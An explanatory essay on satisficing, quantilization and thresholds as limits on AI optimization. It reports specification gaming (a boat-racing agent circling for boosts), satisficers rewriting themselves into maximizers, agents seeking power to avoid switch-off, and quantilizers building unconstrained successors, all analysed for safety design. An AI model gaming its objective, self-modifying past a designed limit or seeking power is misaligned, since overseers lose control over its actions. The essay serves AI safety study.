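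The other three rules all maximize something. This is least obvious for the rule that maximizes the chance of reaching 60, which resembles robust satisficing with known probabilities, but a simplification in Simon's 1955 paper makes it clear. As Giarlotta and Petralia describe it, Simon considered a payoff function with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and −1 for an unsatisfactory one. If treating 60 patients is satisfactory, A has an expected payoff of 1, C has 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and B has 0. In general the expected payoff is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of a satisfactory outcome, so the scheme with the best chance also has the highest expected payoff. A program that follows this rule therefore maximizes expected value on a scale that only distinguishes satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones.

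Simon didn't use the two values this way. His chooser looks for an option whose possible consequences are all satisfactory, which doesn't require knowing their probabilities. That rule also selects A. If A were unavailable, it would select nothing, while a program maximizing its chance of success would choose C.

A designer can also build "good enough" into a finer utility scale. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, imagine a problem-solver who can have a 55-move solution for certain or gamble on a coin toss between 10 moves and 90. The gamble takes 50 moves on average, so she would take it if she cared only about expected length. But if she assigns a utility of 1 to 10 moves, 0.6 to 55 and 0 to 90, the certain solution is worth 0.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. Hansson and Mayer describe the 55-move solution as good enough, yet she chooses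 it because it has the highest expected utility.

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which introduces a research project on agents that don't maximize, defines a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action that scores highest on it, at least approximately. A broader definition could make every agent a maximizer, since any choice maximizes some function. A program that looks for the highest chance of treating 60 patients fits the narrower definition, and it would spend the rest of the agency's budget on precautions if that raised the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

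### When the stated objective is wrong

AI researchers have studied thresholds and similar limits mainly because a system's stated objective may not match what its designers want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game got its highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

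A milder problem arises even when an agent's estimates are right on average. Suppose the number of patients a clinic would treat varies across sites in a bell curve around 7,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and survey errors follow a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation. If the agency surveys twenty sites and builds on the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 9,640, but the clinic will treat only about 8,320 patients on average. Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. It occurs because the site with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the survey overestimated.

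Accepting a good-enough option doesn't eliminate the optimizer's curse. If the agency takes the first site with an estimate of at least 8,000 patients, the average estimate will be about 8,830, but the clinic will treat about 7,920. This shortfall is smaller than if the agency had chosen the site with the highest estimate, but the clinic treats 400 fewer patients, before counting any savings on surveys.

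A better response is to correct the estimates before comparing them, and still maximize expected value. Since the survey errors here are as large as the real differences between sites, the best guess for each site is halfway between its survey result and 7,000. An estimate of 9,640 becomes 8,320, which is what the agency will get on average. When some surveys are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the choice. For example, an estimate of 9,000 from a survey with a typical error of 2,000 becomes 7,400, while an estimate of 8,400 from a survey with a typical error of 500 becomes 8,120, so the agency should prefer the second site.

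The correction works only if the agency knows roughly how its estimates go wrong. It can allow for careless surveyors by checking their past results, but a consideration that nobody thought to include in the objective is much harder to allow for.

### Whether a satisficer would stay one

An agent that only needs enough expected value might seem safer than a maximizer if its objective is wrong, because it has no need to push the objective to an extreme. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this safety may not last if the agent can rewrite its own program. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected value, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. By the satisficer's own measure, then, having a maximizer in its place would be at least as good:

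E[U(a maximizer exists)] ≥ E[U(a satisficer exists)]

If planning is hard and rewriting its own program is easy, a satisficer's simplest way to reach its threshold may be to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer do the planning. Armstrong concluded that unless designers find a very careful way to forbid this, they should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave a case in which the agent has to rewrite itself. Sally the Satisficer requires an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected value is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and get 10, for an expected value of 9. Sally therefore meets her threshold only if she becomes a maximizer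 before the coin toss.

Other readers pointed out that if Sally could already expect 9, both changing and staying as she was would meet her threshold, so her rule would favour neither. They also noted that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance would not need to change, because it could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that the threshold permits an agent to become a maximizer, and occasionally requires it, but not that most satisficers would become one. This possibility should still worry a designer who wanted the threshold to prevent maximizing.

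The argument doesn't apply to a program that maximizes its chance of treating at least 60 patients. If that program turned itself into an expected-value maximizer, it would choose scheme B over scheme A and halve its chance of success. But it may go to other extremes. Armstrong notes that an agent whose utility stops rising after a certain number of paperclips may count the ones it has over and over, since each recount can make it slightly more certain of the total.

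A threshold may also do little to stop an agent from seeking power, that is, from keeping many outcomes within reach. Suppose a machine can reach only one outcome if someone switches it off, and nine others if it stays on. For most ways of assigning values to the ten outcomes, most of the good-enough ones are among the nine. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) formalizes this kind of reasoning. Its results cover both agents that maximize and agents that choose at random from the better options.

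### Choosing at random from the better plans

The danger of random choice depends on which options the agent draws from. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed drawing from actions people might ordinarily take. Taylor called this quantilization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing. The designer supplies a base distribution, which might give the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions a person might take.

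A quantilizer can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

If we multiply both sides by the harm each action does and sum over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

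Suppose the agency's planners are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and the stated objective scores them at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 10,000 patients. Every score is accurate except the highest, which belongs to a plan that would treat nobody.

| Rule | Average score | Chance of the bad plan | Patients treated on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the planners (q = 1) | 5,005 | 0.1% | 4,995 |
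| Pick from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 9,505 | 1% | 9,405 |
| Pick from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 9,955 | 10% | 8,955 |
| Maximize the score | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

Here it is best to pick from the top 45 plans. If the bad plan did serious harm, and so fell short of its score by 100,000 patients instead of 10,000, it would be best to pick from the top 141. A designer can therefore derive this threshold from the expected harm of ordinary plans, much as a searcher derives a reservation value from the cost of search, but only if she knows what that expected harm is.

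Carey explains when Taylor's quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If the designer knows only limits on how much the objective overrates ordinary behaviour on average and how far it could underrate any action, no rule guarantees a better result than a quantilizer with a suitable q. If the objective could underrate an action by any amount but overrate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or maximizing gives the best guarantee. If both errors could be unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything.

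The random choice is essential. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that instead maximizes a combination of its objective and its resemblance to human behaviour tends to settle on a single action, and all the hidden harm could lie in that action.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty objectives. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the objective rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward and stay up, but the objective rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizers scored high on the faulty objectives but did badly at the real tasks, and quantilizers did better than they did on all three. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation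 on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results give it little direct support.

Quantilization offers a partial answer to Armstrong. If people would hand a decision over to a maximizer only once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000. But this bound covers only a single decision. Over ten separate decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when situations repeat.

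*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises several further problems. It compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe only if most of the apples are good. It is unclear where a designer would get a distribution she could trust. She may be tempted to keep lowering q, because doing so seems to improve results until they suddenly fail. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, so the agents it builds may not have the same limit.

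### Aiming for a range

An agent's target can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents a planning method for such agents. The user chooses several measures and specifies an "aspiration set" of acceptable expected totals. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each.

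Before each step, the agent works out which expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It gives each action a target and chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the overall expected total inside the aspiration set. If the aspiration is exactly 60, and one action leads to an expected total of 50 and another to 90, the agent takes the first with probability ¾ and the second with probability ¼. After seeing the result, it sets new targets for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues proved that the method always meets a feasible aspiration in expectation if the agent has an accurate model of its environment and can never return to an earlier state. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of possible state transitions.

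An agent that aspires to 60 to 65 expected patients may choose outreach scheme A or C, but not B. It may also choose A with probability ⅞ and B with probability ⅛, since the average is then 65. This gamble has a 6.25% chance of treating nobody, so the designer can exclude it by adding that chance as a second measure and requiring it to be at most 5%.

An agent can usually meet an aspiration in many ways, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to apply safety criteria. *Aspiration-based designs 1* suggests that an agent could prefer actions that change its environment less or are less unusual. Much of the safety then comes from those criteria, because an agent could cause harm while keeping its expected total in the right range. The project's introduction also notes that an agent might get others to maximize for it, but leaves a rule against this outside its scope.

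### Thresholds on what a language model writes

The rule that selected scheme C maximizes one quantity while keeping another above a minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar rule to language models. It introduces SITAlign, a method that makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmlessness score above a threshold. The usual alternative is a weighted sum of the scores, which allows a large enough gain in helpfulness to compensate for any loss of harmlessness.

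SITAlign adjusts a language model's output during generation, without retraining the model. At each step it takes some likely next tokens, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be if it continued with each one, and adjusts their probabilities. It gives harmlessness no extra weight if the answer would meet the harmlessness threshold anyway. A penalty keeps the result close to what the original model would have produced.

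The case for using a threshold in SITAlign rests on a small experiment. The researchers had a language model write 20 answers to each prompt in a set, and a second model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers thought pushing the score higher might be unnecessary. In their main test, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold and beat the leading multi-objective method by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answer as better or equally good. In a similar test with a humour threshold, the improvement was about 10%.

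These results show that a threshold on one quality can leave more room to improve another. They are weaker evidence on whether the threshold keeps people safe. The constraint applies to an expected score, so a model equally likely to write an answer scoring 0 or −24 would meet a threshold of −12. A limit on the chance of scoring below −12 would exclude such a model. The 90% figure also comes from answers that the model wrote without trying to meet the threshold. If a system steers its answers towards a score of −12, the score may become a less reliable sign of harmlessness.

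### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, replacing a faulty objective with a better one would take an enormous amount of information. In their model, a designer gives an agent an objective that only approximates her own, and both objectives depend only on outcomes. The agent then learns all about its environment and maximizes the objective it was given.

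They measure its results against two baselines. A robot that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes might rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for her. Results count as catastrophic if they fall below a safety threshold, V, which lies between these baselines. The theorem says that to stay above V on average, the stated objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

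(1 ÷ p) × [V log₂(V ÷ v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) ÷ (1 − v))]

Here v is slightly above the average value of maximizing an unrelated objective. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing it by p makes the result larger because the agent may be unable to bring about a given safe outcome, so the designer has to describe a long list of alternatives.

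If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the bracketed expression is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. That is far more than a person could write down, but much less than the data that companies use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues think realistic requirements are vastly larger, since one outcome might take terabytes to describe and a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

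The result also depends on how well an agent can generalize. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome says nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because an agent may find it no easier to reach a given group than a single outcome. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

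The theorem is also relevant to the suggestion that an agent should correct its estimates and go on maximizing. The bound holds even when the stated objective is the best possible estimate of the designer's wishes given everything she has communicated, but the agent can't revise that estimate as it learns about the world. In the model, ordinary behaviour tends to have tolerable results, which is evidence about which outcomes are safe. An agent with accurate beliefs about how its objective might be wrong could use that evidence, and by maximizing expected value it would do at least as well on average as the robot that knows nothing. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against fixing an objective in advance than against maximizing expected value. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning what their designers want. However, giving an agent accurate beliefs about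 its own errors may be very difficult.

If the objective has to stay fixed, they recommend limiting the agent's capabilities. They proved that however little information the designer provides, some objective and some degree of optimization will do better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed ways of behaving can turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it. The limit penalizes the agent for departing from a default way of behaving, as quantilization does in a different form, rather than setting a threshold on value. A threshold on the stated objective could fail in this model, because most of the outcomes a capable agent can reach are bad, and a high score may do little to distinguish the good ones.

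### Why faster computers may make this worse

When a search needs less computation, the case for settling for a good-enough plan is usually weaker, but it may be stronger if the objective is wrong. Suppose one plan in every thousand is bad but has a higher score than any good plan. If a program draws ten plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, it will choose a bad plan about 1% of the time. The chance is about 10% with 100 draws, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. A threshold based on the computation each draw needs would make the problem worse, because the threshold rises as that amount falls.

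Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't fully capture their intentions in an objective, and that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will turn these errors into serious failures, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. The same uncertainty is a problem for their proposal, because developers can't be sure that a given limit is low enough.

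The program could also use more computing to check plans. If it could detect and discard 99% of the bad ones, even with 100 draws it would choose a bad plan only about 0.1% of the time. The danger therefore grows only if the program's ability to find high scores improves faster than its ability to tell which scores are genuine.

This reason for settling differs from Simon's because it would remain even with unlimited computation. It also doesn't support Slote's view that people may settle for enough when they could easily do better. Slote's warrior chose the smaller wish without doubting that the larger one would do more good. A designer who uses a quantilizer wants to do as much good as possible, and turns down the highest-scoring plan because she doubts it would do the most good. If a reliable check removed that doubt, she would have no reason to refuse the plan.

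### The good that a limit gives up

Limiting optimization gives worse results whenever the objective is right. If all 1,000 scores in the agency's example were accurate, the agency would treat 9,505 patients on average by picking from the top 100 plans, instead of 10,000 with the best plan, which is a modest loss in exchange for protection against disaster.

A quantilizer gives up much more when most of the possible good lies in a few unusual plans. Suppose the top plan is a genuine medical breakthrough that would treat a million patients. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would choose it only 1% of the time and treat about 19,400 patients on average, giving up about 98% of the possible good. It can't distinguish a breakthrough from an error, because both look like rare plans with extraordinary scores. MIRI accepts that agents of this kind reduce the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks.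 Marklund and colleagues likewise say that the great promise of such systems is to do things people don't know how to do, such as cure cancer, and a rule that favours ordinary human actions makes those things unlikely.

A maximizing consequentialist would compare the two risks. Suppose the top plan will either treat a million patients or do an equal amount of harm, and the agency could otherwise treat 9,500. The plan has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 50.5%. An agent that could estimate this chance reliably could maximize expected value directly. Quantilization is for a designer without a trustworthy estimate, who must accept that her agent will sometimes reject a plan that would have worked.
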